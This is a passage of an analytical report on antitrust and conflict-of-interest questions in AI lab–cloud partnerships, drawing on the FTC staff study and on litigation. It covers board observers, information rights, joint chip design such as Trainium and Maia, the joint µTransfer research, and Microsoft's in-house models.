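Unlike Hoffman, who was a director at OpenAI, Templeton was an observer. In November 2024, Musk added section 8 claims about both of them to his lawsuit and asked the court to forbid any further overlap. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that there was no overlap left to forbid because Hoffman and Templeton had already left those roles.

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission filed their statement on 10 January 2025 to explain how they thought the court should read the law. They took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true.

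The agencies argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim. They relied on TRW v. FTC, a 1981 appeal in which the court let the FTC's case continue even though the director had resigned, decided not to stand again and sworn to avoid unlawful seats in future. The agencies added that harm can continue after an overlap ends. If a director took confidential plans to a competitor, the competitor still has them after the director leaves.

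They wrote that an observer "may be" a director under section 8 "in certain circumstances". The main test is whether the company is acting as a director through the person it sends. If Microsoft could not lawfully put an executive on OpenAI's board, it should not be able to do so by calling the executive an observer. Whether Microsoft acted as a director through Templeton would depend on evidence about what she did and whom she reported to.

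One part of the FTC and DOJ's statement says flatly that nobody can escape liability by serving as a board observer, but a more careful passage makes liability depend on the facts of each case. Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ*, a memo by a US law firm, therefore goes a little too far when it reads the agencies as putting observers under the same prohibition as directors. The case against an observer who attends two meetings and says nothing would be weaker than the case against one who joins every discussion and reports back to a product team.

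The agencies also argued that a shared director could count as unfair competition under California law, even where section 8 did not apply. Two Republican members of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the filing but not this argument. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) wrote that the argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law". Neither objected to the filing's position on observers, so that position had support from both parties. Ferguson became chairman of the FTC later that month.

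The court did not decide whether section 8 applies to board observers. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim because Musk and his fellow plaintiffs had no standing, the legal right to bring it. She accepted that a defendant cannot normally stop a lawsuit by giving up the disputed conduct after the suit has begun. But Hoffman and Templeton had left before the plaintiffs brought the claim, so the plaintiffs had to show that they faced a real threat of future harm, and they had no evidence of one.

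Timing therefore decided the outcome. Musk filed his original complaint within a month of Templeton's departure, but it did not mention section 8. A private plaintiff seeking a ruling on an observer should probably sue while the observer still holds the seat. A partner that receives a warning can avoid such a ruling by giving up the seat quickly.

In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims about OpenAI's charitable mission too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Attention then turned to a possible second phase on competition law, and the judge had remarked on how much competition the industry has (Swift, 2026). In July she issued an order that could allow the competition claims to proceed, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). Because she had already dismissed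 the section 8 claim, a second phase may not address the question of board observers either.

Companies still have reason to take the agencies' view seriously. In December 2024, the Chinese technology company Tencent responded to Justice Department scrutiny, without a court ruling, by removing two directors from the board of Epic Games, a US game developer in which it had invested. It also gave up its right to appoint Epic's directors or observers on its own. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* still advised boards to prepare for more enforcement.

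### Whether a partner should have an observer

Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, so it had a fair claim to know how the directors were running the lab. It could not choose those directors, and it was selling products built on OpenAI's models. A board observer could have warned it of a change in strategy or a shortage of money before either became a crisis. The lab can also benefit. OpenAI argued in court that experienced investors give better advice on management and finance when they can see confidential information.

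The same argument counts against a partner that is also a competitor. OpenAI told the court that an investor with a meaningful role in a rival could misuse what it learned. Altman said in a declaration that certain investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round would lose their right to confidential information if they made non-passive investments in competitors. He called this standard industry practice. The court's account of the declaration does not name the investors, so the condition may not have applied to Microsoft. But the risk of misuse must be at least as great when the investor develops rival models itself.

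Promises of confidentiality only partly solve this. An observer who doesn't pass on a document will still remember its contents, and if the observer is an executive who works on partnerships, those contents will be relevant to decisions they have to make. A partner could reduce the problem by sending a lawyer or a retired executive with no part in its AI business, but it would then get less useful advice about what it had learned.

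Observers can also affect directors without saying anything. While Templeton attended, OpenAI depended on Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. Directors who wanted to discuss a second supplier, or to delay a model that Microsoft planned to sell, might well have spoken less freely in front of her. They could have asked her to leave, but Microsoft would then have known that they were discussing something it might not like.

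An observer would probably also not have warned Microsoft of Altman's dismissal, the surprise that led to the seat. Four of OpenAI's six directors made the decision without telling the other two, one of whom chaired the board, so they were unlikely to have discussed it in front of Microsoft.

For a partner that builds competing models, a contractual right to advance notice seems better than a board observer seat. The lab would have to tell the partner about certain decisions, such as a change of chief executive or a sale of the company, but the partner would not see the rest of the board's business. If the lab failed to give notice, the partner could sue for breach of contract, though by then the decision might be hard to reverse. A notice right also carries less risk under section 8 of the Clayton Act, because nobody from the partner takes part in board meetings.

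ASML, by contrast, does not sell AI models and would gain little from copying Mistral's, so Mistral can take its advice with much less risk.

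## What partners learn about a lab, and the conflict when they compete with it

Microsoft kept receiving information from OpenAI after giving up its observer seat, according to the FTC staff report. Partners learn much of what they know about a lab through contracts and everyday business, and some of it is probably more recent and detailed than what directors see at a board meeting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use this information to improve their own AI models or sell more of them.

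### What partners can see without a board role

Some of this knowledge comes through an information right, a contractual right to receive a lab's financial, technical or strategic information. Partners learn the rest by supplying the lab's computing or selling its models. The table lists the main channels that FTC staff found in the companies' documents and shows what at least one partner could see by September 2024.

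| Channel | What the partner learns | What FTC staff found |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to an investor | Revenue, forecasts and financial condition | A contract required financial and performance reports in at least one partnership |
| Updates on the lab's direct sales | Weekly revenue trends and customer numbers | At least one partner received them |
| Sales through the partner's cloud | Which models customers use, and how much | All three partners sell models this way |
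| Orders for computing | The chips, networks and data centres the lab will need | At least one partner valued this highly |
| Technical exchange | Model specifications and training methods | Several partnerships gave access to core technology |
| Use of the lab's models | Outputs that can serve as training data | At least one partner planned to train its own models on them |

Partners have ordinary reasons to want most of this information. An investor has to value its stake, a reseller has to bill customers, and a supplier has to know how much capacity to build. But one company that answered the FTC's questions called labs' financial information "very sensitive", and in at least one case a lab's revenue forecasts apparently reached the partner's board.

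The updates on direct sales are especially revealing. A lab sells its models to software developers through cloud providers and through its own API, a service that lets other programs send requests to a model. Amazon bills its own customers for Claude, so it knows how much it has sold, but it would not normally know how much Anthropic had sold directly or through Google. FTC staff noted that a partner might have no other way to learn a lab's revenue on a rival cloud. With those figures, a partner could work out what share of the lab's business it handled and which customers preferred to buy elsewhere.

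A cloud provider learns about a lab's sales on its platform whether or not it has invested in the lab. Microsoft said in 2024 that its catalogue held nearly 1,700 models, so it could see demand for the products of many developers it had not invested in. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of other companies' models and based business decisions on the results. Labs take this risk whenever they sell through a company that also makes models.

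A lab's orders for computing reveal its plans furthest ahead. One cloud provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which the FTC also quoted in a blog post about the study. The provider expected to be better placed to compete in chips, networks and data centres.

Anthropic expects to pay a further $125 billion to $150 billion for computing that Google and other providers will deliver on Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, Hindustan Times reports. Google therefore has a good idea, years in advance, of how fast a competitor expects to grow. Google would not learn from such an order how Anthropic trains its models, but it might infer how large the next models will be from details of the chips and how they connect.

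### Know-how and training data

A partner that wants to build better models needs technical knowledge more than sales figures. Several of the partnerships gave cloud providers access to some of the labs' models, training methods or source code, under licences that set how the providers could use them. Engineers who work inside the other company also bring knowledge back. Early in one partnership, a cloud provider's list of possible joint projects included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning lessons about the first and most expensive stage of training.

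Some partners clearly wanted to learn from the labs. One wanted to learn the "art" of refining models, and at least one described its partnerships as "a bridge until our own model is competitive". This should worry a lab more than ordinary curiosity about its methods, because such a partner may need the lab for only a few years. But the documents also show that executives at one cloud provider agreed it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab.

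At least one cloud provider could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on those outputs. Its staff wrote that this could speed up development and help them judge the value of high-quality training data. Another provider was interested in getting a lab's data directly.

Training one model on another's answers, often called distillation, can be much cheaper than independently working out how to produce answers of the same quality. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of copying their technology this way, according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. The FTC staff did not report whether the cloud provider had its partner's permission or whether it carried out the plan. If their contract allowed the training, the provider had not misused anything, though the lab might later regret selling that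 right.

Partners can also share data with the lab. At least one lab sought, or planned to seek, access to training data from its partner's own products. Cloud providers hold a lot of material that labs cannot collect from the open web, such as private messages and what people type into forms. A lab that gets this data also benefits from close ties, although the users who wrote the messages may not expect a second company to train on them.

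### One company in five roles

Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing, resells Claude, uses Claude in its own products and develops rival models. None of these roles is improper, but Amazon can use what it learns in one role, or the power that role gives it, to gain an advantage in another.

The table covers every pair of roles. It lists possible gains, and the last column lists what would reduce the value of the partner's stake.

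| Two roles | What the partner could gain | What it could lose as an investor |
|---|---|---|
| Investor and rival | Use the lab's forecasts to choose where its own models should compete | Growth in the lab's most promising markets |
| Supplier and rival | Give scarce chips to its own models first | Sales the lab has no capacity to serve |
| Reseller and rival | Steer customers to its own models, or copy what sells | Part of the lab's revenue |
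| Customer and rival | Train its own models on the lab's outputs | The technical lead that supports the lab's value |
| Investor and supplier | Provide money only if the lab spends it on the partner's computing | Profit, if the lab could buy more cheaply elsewhere |
| Investor and reseller | Demand higher fees when it knows the lab needs money | Profit on each sale through its cloud |
| Investor and customer | Demand low prices when it knows the lab needs money | Revenue from a large buyer |
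| Supplier and reseller | Offer more chips in return for better sales terms | Sales through competing clouds |
| Supplier and customer | Offer more chips in return for cheap or early use of models | Revenue, and the trust of other buyers |
| Reseller and customer | See what other buyers pay and insist on paying less | Revenue from its own purchases |

When the partner is not acting as a rival, it and the lab mostly argue about price, as large companies often do with their suppliers. Rivalry makes the conflict worse because the partner may gain from the lab's failure as well as from a better deal. In one internal document, a cloud provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

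FTC staff gave voice assistants as an example. Amazon has reportedly used Claude to improve Alexa, while AI labs offer their own voice assistants. To get a useful model, Amazon may have to tell Anthropic what Alexa does badly and what it wants Alexa to do next. Anthropic could then learn about a competing product, so the customer is at risk here as well as the lab.

### How much a stake restrains a partner

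Amazon's shareholding gives it a good reason not to harm Anthropic. If Amazon persuaded customers to move $1 billion a year of spending from Claude to its own models, it would gain that revenue but lose its fee for selling Claude.

Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimated that cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales in 2025. The rate may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's payments to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase equals about 35% of the roughly $7.8 billion it sold through cloud providers, though some of the money may have gone to other sellers.

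At those rates, Amazon would give up between $160 million and $350 million in fees. Its net gain would be $650 million to $840 million a year, before the cost of running its own models.

Amazon would also lose money on its stake. Its shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's second-quarter sales of $11.6 billion come to about $46 billion a year, so $1 billion is a little over 2% of its revenue. If the shares fell by the same proportion, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion, four to five times its net gain in a year. The loss would be larger if it included the notes that Amazon has not yet converted into shares.

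This calculation is rough, and the restraint could be weaker than it suggests. The loss would be on paper, and Amazon's own share price might rise if investors thought its models were catching up. The managers who build and sell those models are probably judged on how well the models do, with little regard to Anthropic's share price. Microsoft's holding in Anthropic is also far smaller than Amazon's, so the same diversion of customers would cost it much less.

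Amazon has less to lose as a supplier. Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it doesn't use it all, so a modest fall in Claude sales might not reduce what it pays Amazon. A partner might even be able to tolerate a lab's failure. One cloud provider wrote that if its partner lab ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing capacity built for the lab or use it internally. The provider made that assessment by 2024, when the sums were much smaller, and might find the capacity harder to fill today.

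### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that the cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models, Hindustan Times reports. The company added that its ties to them had already drawn the attention of competition authorities and could do so again.

The prices that individual customers have negotiated for Claude are probably more valuable to know than the standard price, which anyone can look up. If Amazon handles a bank's purchases of Claude, it may know the bank's discount and when its contract ends. Amazon's sales staff could use this to offer the bank one of Amazon's own models at a slightly lower price when the contract is about to end.

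A cloud provider could favour its own models through pricing, placement in its catalogue, integration with its other products, or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These methods can be hard to detect. For example, a customer who sees Amazon's model at the top of a list may reasonably think Amazon put it there because it suits most people.

Anthropic had described the problem more broadly in a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. It wrote that relying on a few partners and suppliers "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest", and warned that this could reduce its access to computing. But it also presented the partnerships as an advantage, because the cloud providers' sales networks reach customers that it would struggle to reach alone.

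Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue them for leaving out an important one. A warning that Amazon could favour its own models is therefore weak evidence that Amazon has done so, and none of the passages quoted by Reuters and Hindustan Times accuses a partner of misconduct. The statement about prices and terms is stronger evidence, because Anthropic said the cloud providers can already see them.

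### Safeguards inside the partner

Contracts between labs and their partners almost certainly include confidentiality terms, but the companies keep most of the text private, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the terms are. A lab also needs the contract to limit how the partner uses what it learns, because a partner can keep the lab's plans secret and still use them in its own products. For example, the contract could let the partner use forecasts of the lab's computing needs only to build data centres.

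An information barrier is a set of rules that keeps sensitive information within one part of a company. The company names the employees who may see the information, stores it separately and records who opens it. The company may also make those employees wait before they move to a competing team. When rivals plan a merger, they often use a "clean team", a small group that studies both companies' sensitive data and gives everyone else only summaries. A cloud provider could use the same method to plan a lab's computing without showing the details to the provider's own model developers.

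There is little public evidence that partners separate their teams this strictly. At least one cloud provider said publicly that one team had decided to invest in its lab while another negotiated the lab's cloud spending. Separate teams may well have done the work, but the documents that FTC staff read suggest that several of the companies saw the investment and the spending as linked. One provider's list of reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment.

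A barrier between investment and cloud sales would not cover the partner's model developers, whose access to information matters most to a lab. In its blog post, the FTC left for future work the question of how cloud providers share information among their AI, investment and cloud teams. The study therefore does not establish that a lab's secrets are kept from the people building competing models, or that those people routinely receive them.

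Limits on the use of customer data are better documented. Amazon, Google and Microsoft promise in the published terms for their cloud AI services not to train their general models on customers' prompts and answers without permission. Customers can hold them to this, and outside auditors regularly test cloud providers' controls on access to customers' content. A lab that stores its own files with a cloud provider normally gets protection for them too.

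But such terms mainly protect what customers write and store. They do less to stop a provider from studying how often customers use a model or how much they spend on it, and those records are the most useful for deciding which competing model to build.

Recusal, the rule that keeps directors with a conflict out of a decision, is harder to apply to a partner's senior managers. A chief executive who runs both a cloud business and an AI business has to decide how to divide scarce chips between a lab and the company's own models. Whoever makes that decision has to know what both need, so an information barrier usually can't extend to the top of the company. None of the three cloud providers appears to have published a recusal rule for this situation.

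Labs can also protect themselves by spreading their work across several partners. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through three large clouds, so no single provider can see all its sales from billing alone. This protection disappears if an information right requires the lab to report its total revenue every week.

### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for a little over $14 billion. Scale supplied training data to many of Meta's competitors in developing AI models. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

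Scale's workers write examples and rank a model's answers, and developers use the results to make the model behave as people prefer. FTC staff describe this as labour-intensive work that developers often give to contractors. To get useful data, a developer may have to show the contractor an unreleased model or explain what it does badly. Scale therefore held the sort of knowledge that Meta could have used against Scale's customers.

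Google was reportedly Scale's largest customer and had planned to spend about $200 million with it in 2025. Within days of the Meta deal, journalists reported that Google was planning to leave and was talking to other suppliers. Google was reportedly concerned that Meta might learn about its research and plans. Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI were also reportedly pulling back. OpenAI ended its work with Scale too, but said it had begun to do so before the deal.

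Scale said that it remained independent and would continue to protect customers' data. Meta's shares in Scale reportedly carried no votes, but this does not seem to have reassured Google, apparently because it was more worried about what Meta might find out than about Meta giving Scale orders.

Google's withdrawal is good evidence that developers take such conflicts seriously, since Google had a large contract with Scale and acted before anyone had shown that Scale had leaked anything. But the Meta deal was probably not the only cause. Google had reportedly been seeking more data suppliers for over a year, and some customers may have doubted that Scale would do as well without Wang. In July 2025 Scale cut about 14% of its employees, and its new chief executive blamed the cuts partly on expanding too quickly.

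Anthropic has provoked a similar reaction among its customers. In April 2026 it released Claude Design, which some people saw as a competitor to its partner Figma's design software. Start-up founders and software executives later said they had begun turning to other models after seeing Anthropic compete with companies like theirs, according to Hindustan Times. The models they chose were also cheaper, so distrust may not have been their only reason.

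Google could replace Scale with other data suppliers, and a software company can often switch to a different model with modest effort. Far fewer companies can supply the amount of computing a lab needs, and the largest cloud providers all develop competing models. OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore stay with a partner they distrust.

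## How joint research and engineering are organised

A lab that cannot easily leave a partner has to keep working with it. Amazon develops models that compete with Claude, but it says Anthropic's engineers are in touch with its chip designers "on an almost daily basis".

### Research, engineering and product work

Companies use the word "collaboration" for many kinds of work. In joint research, people from both companies try to answer a general question, such as how to choose the settings for training a large model. In joint engineering, they make particular chips, computers and software work well together. In product integration, the partner builds the lab's finished model into a product it sells. For example, Microsoft adapted Anthropic's technology for Copilot Cowork, an assistant that carries out office tasks (The Decoder, *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*).

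The table shows the usual arrangements. Most of the contracts are secret, so the entries on ownership are partly inferred from who sells or publishes the result.

| | Joint research | Joint engineering | Product integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The researchers, with their managers' approval | The partner plans the hardware, and the lab explains what its models need | The partner's product managers |
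| Who does the work | A few researchers from each company | Large teams at the partner and specialists at the lab | Mostly the partner's product teams |
| How often they meet | As the project requires | Almost daily at Amazon and Anthropic | Regularly, and more often before a launch |
| Who owns the result | The authors' employers, though anyone can use published ideas | The partner owns the chips and data centres; the lab keeps its models | The partner owns the product and the lab owns the model |
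| Who may publish | Both companies normally have to agree | Each describes its own part and leaves out trade secrets | Both announce launches |
| Public evidence | A few papers | Company statements, talks and the FTC study | Many products on sale |

### Embedded engineers

FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships they studied provided for embedded engineers, who work inside one company while employed by the other. These engineers could join the host company's teams, develop products with them and spend most of their time there. One company described embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property.

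Much of what a lab knows is hard to write down. A document can list the settings a lab used to train a model, but an engineer who worked with the team also knows which settings failed and what the warning signs were.

Another document that FTC staff read described work that senior engineers and data scientists might do with a partner: making models answer faster, improving fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), supporting the main training runs and studying new model designs. This goes well beyond the technical support a cloud customer normally gets, although the document only records an interest in such work and does not prove that all of it happened.

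The labs' engineers also met regularly with the cloud providers to resolve problems that were "blocking" them, a service for which an ordinary customer might have to pay extra. One company told the FTC that product and business staff could join meetings with its partner to offer suggestions or give updates on performance and finances, so the partner could also learn commercial information at technical meetings. Microsoft and OpenAI had a separate Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release.

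### Designing chips together

FTC staff found that more than one cloud provider planned to develop chips jointly with an AI lab. The lab tests the provider's chips on real models and reports what slows them down, and the provider uses this to improve the next version. One participant estimated that the work had given cloud providers more performance for their money. At least one provider also wanted to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

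Amazon and Anthropic have described this sort of work in the most detail. Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up it bought in 2015 for $350 million, according to Semafor. Annapurna designs Trainium, a chip for training and running AI models. Nvidia's AI chips cost up to $40,000 each at the time, Fortune (2025) reported, so Amazon could save a lot of money by making its own. But it needed a demanding customer to show that Trainium could handle the largest models.

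Amazon announced in October 2023 that it would develop future chips with partners like Anthropic. A year later, Anthropic said its engineers were writing kernels, small programs that run operations on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. It said they also contribute to Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium, and work with Annapurna's designers on later chips.

Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's work on running Claude on Trainium, described some of that work at an Amazon conference in December 2025 (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The most valuable part of the chip multiplies matrices, and Gray said an engineer's main task is to keep that part busy. In one operation, it kept stopping while other parts of the chip moved results around in many small steps. Gray's team rewrote the kernel to use fewer, larger steps, making the operation 13% faster. In another calculation,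 the team doubled the speed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

Most of Claude's traffic ran on Trainium2 by then, so even a 13% gain in one operation could free many chips for other customers.

Amazon learns which operations slow the chip down. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, described one example at the same event. Faster 8-bit multiplication helps less than expected if the chip must then wait for softmax, a step that turns scores into proportions and needs more precise numbers. Annapurna therefore gave Trainium3 an instruction that runs softmax four times as fast. Diamant credited Amazon's own team with spotting the problem, so the example doesn't show that Anthropic asked for the change. Amazon also says that feedback from training Claude shapes its next chips and that Anthropic's engineers discuss major design decisions with Annapurna.

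Gray joked that he would not show the audience Claude's design because Anthropic still had some trade secrets. Annapurna's engineers may see more in private. Even without seeing the design, an expert could infer a fair amount about the model from a detailed record of what a chip does, which shows the size of the calculations and how often chips exchange data.

### Who benefits from Trainium

Amazon did not say in its 2026 announcement who owns the ideas that come out of this work. Amazon makes the chips and rents them to anyone, so it presumably owns the chip designs. Anthropic seems to keep much of its software private. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium using its own inference engine (the program that manages requests to a model) and kernels written entirely for its own use.

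Anthropic's suggestions can still help its competitors. Amazon says the suggestions benefit its other customers, and it has agreed to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of Trainium computing capacity, according to TechCrunch's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*. The same chip designers will therefore serve two rival labs as well as Amazon's own model developers. Anthropic may accept this because it gets better chips sooner and its private kernels should let it get more performance from them than a newcomer could.

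Amazon controls everything in Project Rainier, the group of data centres it built for Anthropic, from the chips and servers to the layout of the buildings and the software that runs them, Verdict reports. Anthropic mainly influences what the system has to do and how big it has to be.

About 500,000 Trainium2 chips were in use at Project Rainier in October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025). James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, later told Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that almost a million were training and serving Claude. Amazon's 2026 announcement still gives a figure of nearly half a million for Rainier, so some of the chips Bradbury counted may be elsewhere.

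Anthropic is also learning to design its own chips, and confirmed in August 2026 that it planned to develop one (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026). The chip is for inference, the work of answering users' requests, and Samsung will reportedly make it (Martindale, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) reports that the team had only 15 people in November, so Anthropic will probably need its partners' chips for years. But engineers who know where Trainium slows Claude down have a good idea of what to do differently in the new chip.

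### Microsoft's supercomputers for OpenAI

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was one of the main advocates of the OpenAI partnership. In a June 2019 email, he warned Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in training large models. Its engineers had needed about six months to reproduce Google's BERT-large language model because their computing systems were inadequate. The US Justice Department released the email in 2024 in its antitrust case against Google. The email suggests that Microsoft wanted OpenAI partly as a customer that would force it to build better systems.

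Microsoft announced its first supercomputer for OpenAI, with 10,000 graphics processors, in May 2020. Microsoft designed it for OpenAI's models and gave OpenAI exclusive use of it. In documents that the FTC cites, Microsoft described it as one of the world's five largest publicly known supercomputers and credited its own engineers, Microsoft Research, OpenAI and Nvidia with building it. OpenAI mainly explained what its training runs needed and found out what broke.

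Scott continued to represent this work in public. In May 2024 he compared the 2020 machine to a shark and two later machines to an orca and a whale, without giving their sizes.

The companies also worked together on Maia, Microsoft's own AI chip. Sam Altman said that Microsoft had shown OpenAI the designs and that the two had refined the chip and tested it with OpenAI's models. In November 2025, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to the chips and systems OpenAI was developing, apart from consumer devices. He said Microsoft had earlier given OpenAI some of its own technology because they had built the supercomputers together.

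Microsoft therefore seems to have gained more transferable knowledge from OpenAI than a company that only rented out computing capacity would have. It kept the machines and the experience of building them, and could use both for other customers and eventually for its own models.

### A joint paper on training settings

The best-documented joint research between Microsoft and OpenAI is µTransfer, a method for choosing the settings of a large model by experimenting on a small one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Five of the paper's ten authors worked at Microsoft and five at OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

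Before training a model, developers must choose many settings, known as hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A poor choice can ruin a training run, but testing many choices on a very large model costs too much. Developers would like to find the best settings on a small model and copy them to the large one, but with the usual methods the best settings change with the model's size. In one of the paper's experiments, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as a small network grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide.

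Part of the reason is that each unit in a network adds up signals from many others. If *n* signals are random, many cancel out, and their sum grows roughly in proportion to √*n*. Training aligns the signals, so the sum can grow in proportion to *n* instead. A wide network that starts with signals of a sensible size can therefore produce very large ones after a single training step.

Yang and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the starting values and learning rate of each layer to the network's width. For Adam, a common training method, the rule for the hidden layers between input and output is:

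learning rate at width *n* = learning rate at base width *n*₀ × (*n*₀ / *n*)

The researchers tested the method on a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then copied them to a model with 6.7 billion. The large model was 16 times as wide as the small one, at 4,096 units compared with 256, so its hidden layers used a sixteenth of the learning rate. The tuning used only 7% as much computing as training the large model once.

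The resulting model did better overall than the original GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as the version with 13 billion parameters. It also used a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, and more precise arithmetic than the models it was compared with, which may explain some of the improvement. It did worse on a few tests, but the experiment showed that the method could find good settings for a large model with little computation.

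Microsoft seems to have chosen the research question. *µTransfer* was the fifth paper in a series on the theory of neural networks that Greg Yang had begun at the company. It explains that Microsoft turned to OpenAI to test the method on GPT-3 because the largest models stood to gain most. The two lead authors gave Microsoft addresses for correspondence, and Microsoft released the code for anyone to use.

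Joint papers like this are rare, and OpenAI has since published far less about how it trains its models. In 2023 Microsoft researchers published a study of an early version of GPT-4, but they studied it from the outside and had no OpenAI co-authors. Either lab may do more joint research than it publishes, since a company would most want to keep the most useful results from competitors.

### Who does what inside the partner

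Several parts of Microsoft deal with OpenAI, and their interests differ. Azure, its cloud business, builds data centres and sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft Research studies longer-term questions. Product teams use OpenAI's models in Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Microsoft AI, which Mustafa Suleyman has led since March 2024, builds competing models. Azure benefits when OpenAI's business grows, but a better model from Suleyman's group could make the product teams less dependent on OpenAI.

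In March 2026 Nadella separated two of these jobs more clearly. He put the Copilot teams under Jacob Andreou, who reports directly to Nadella, and Suleyman turned to building advanced models. *Microsoft reposiciona liderança em IA com carta branca para desenvolver a 'superinteligência'* (Exame, 2026) reports that the change had been in preparation for about nine months. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that by August Ali Farhadi was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team and described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

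This arrangement gives the Copilot teams some freedom to choose whichever model works best. Nadella still has to settle any conflict between Azure's largest AI customer and Microsoft's own developers.

In December 2025, Amazon put Peter DeSantis, a long-serving cloud executive, in charge of both its in-house AI models and its chip design, including Annapurna. This created a potential conflict below the chief executive, because DeSantis became responsible for both the engineers who work with Anthropic and the developers who compete with it. Amazon could gain from designing its chips and models together, but Anthropic has more reason to ask who sees its feedback.

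Google Cloud rents chips to Anthropic and sells Claude, while Google DeepMind, which once sought more independence from Google, builds Gemini. Both units depend on the same chips. Google and Anthropic have said much less about how their engineers work together than Amazon has said about Annapurna's work with Anthropic.

Some of the people who build the partners' own models joined through licensing deals with start-ups. Mustafa Suleyman ran Inflection before joining Microsoft. FTC staff note that Adept's former chief executive took charge of a research unit at Amazon, and that the former head of Character.AI became one of three leaders of Google's Gemini. These deals let the partners strengthen their own research without taking people from OpenAI or Anthropic.

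### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft was slow to compete with OpenAI partly because their original contract barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. The contract also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use to train models, according to Inc. Russia. The companies removed these restrictions when they rewrote their agreement in October 2025.

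Suleyman's group had already released a smaller model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The group trained it on 15,000 Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft announced seven models for reasoning, coding, images, transcription and speech. The main one, MAI-Thinking-1, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run.

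Microsoft said that its MAI-Thinking-1 model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. It also tuned its in-house models to suit Maia 200, the latest version of its own chip, and gained 40% in efficiency, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026*. Microsoft had previously worked with OpenAI to design chips and models to suit each other, and could now do this alone.

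*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Microsoft was using its own MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some features of its apps. The company aims to build all its leading models itself by 2030.

On 15 October Suleyman told employees that a new model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the OpenAI model underlying GPT-5.6 and had taken a quarter as much computing to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. The tests measured how well each model predicted patterns in data, so they do not show which model would be more useful in a finished product.

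Suleyman's comparison is unusually direct evidence that information from a partnership reaches the people building rival models. An outside developer could compare its own product with ChatGPT, but would not normally know how much computing power OpenAI had used or be able to test the underlying model.

HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* concludes that OpenAI "effectively helped train its biggest rival". Microsoft said it had trained the seven models from scratch and had not distilled them from any other lab's, which suggests that it did not train them on OpenAI's models. But Microsoft must have learned things that a new competitor would have had to find out for itself, because it had spent seven years building computers for OpenAI and had access to some of its methods.

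### Where cooperation breaks down

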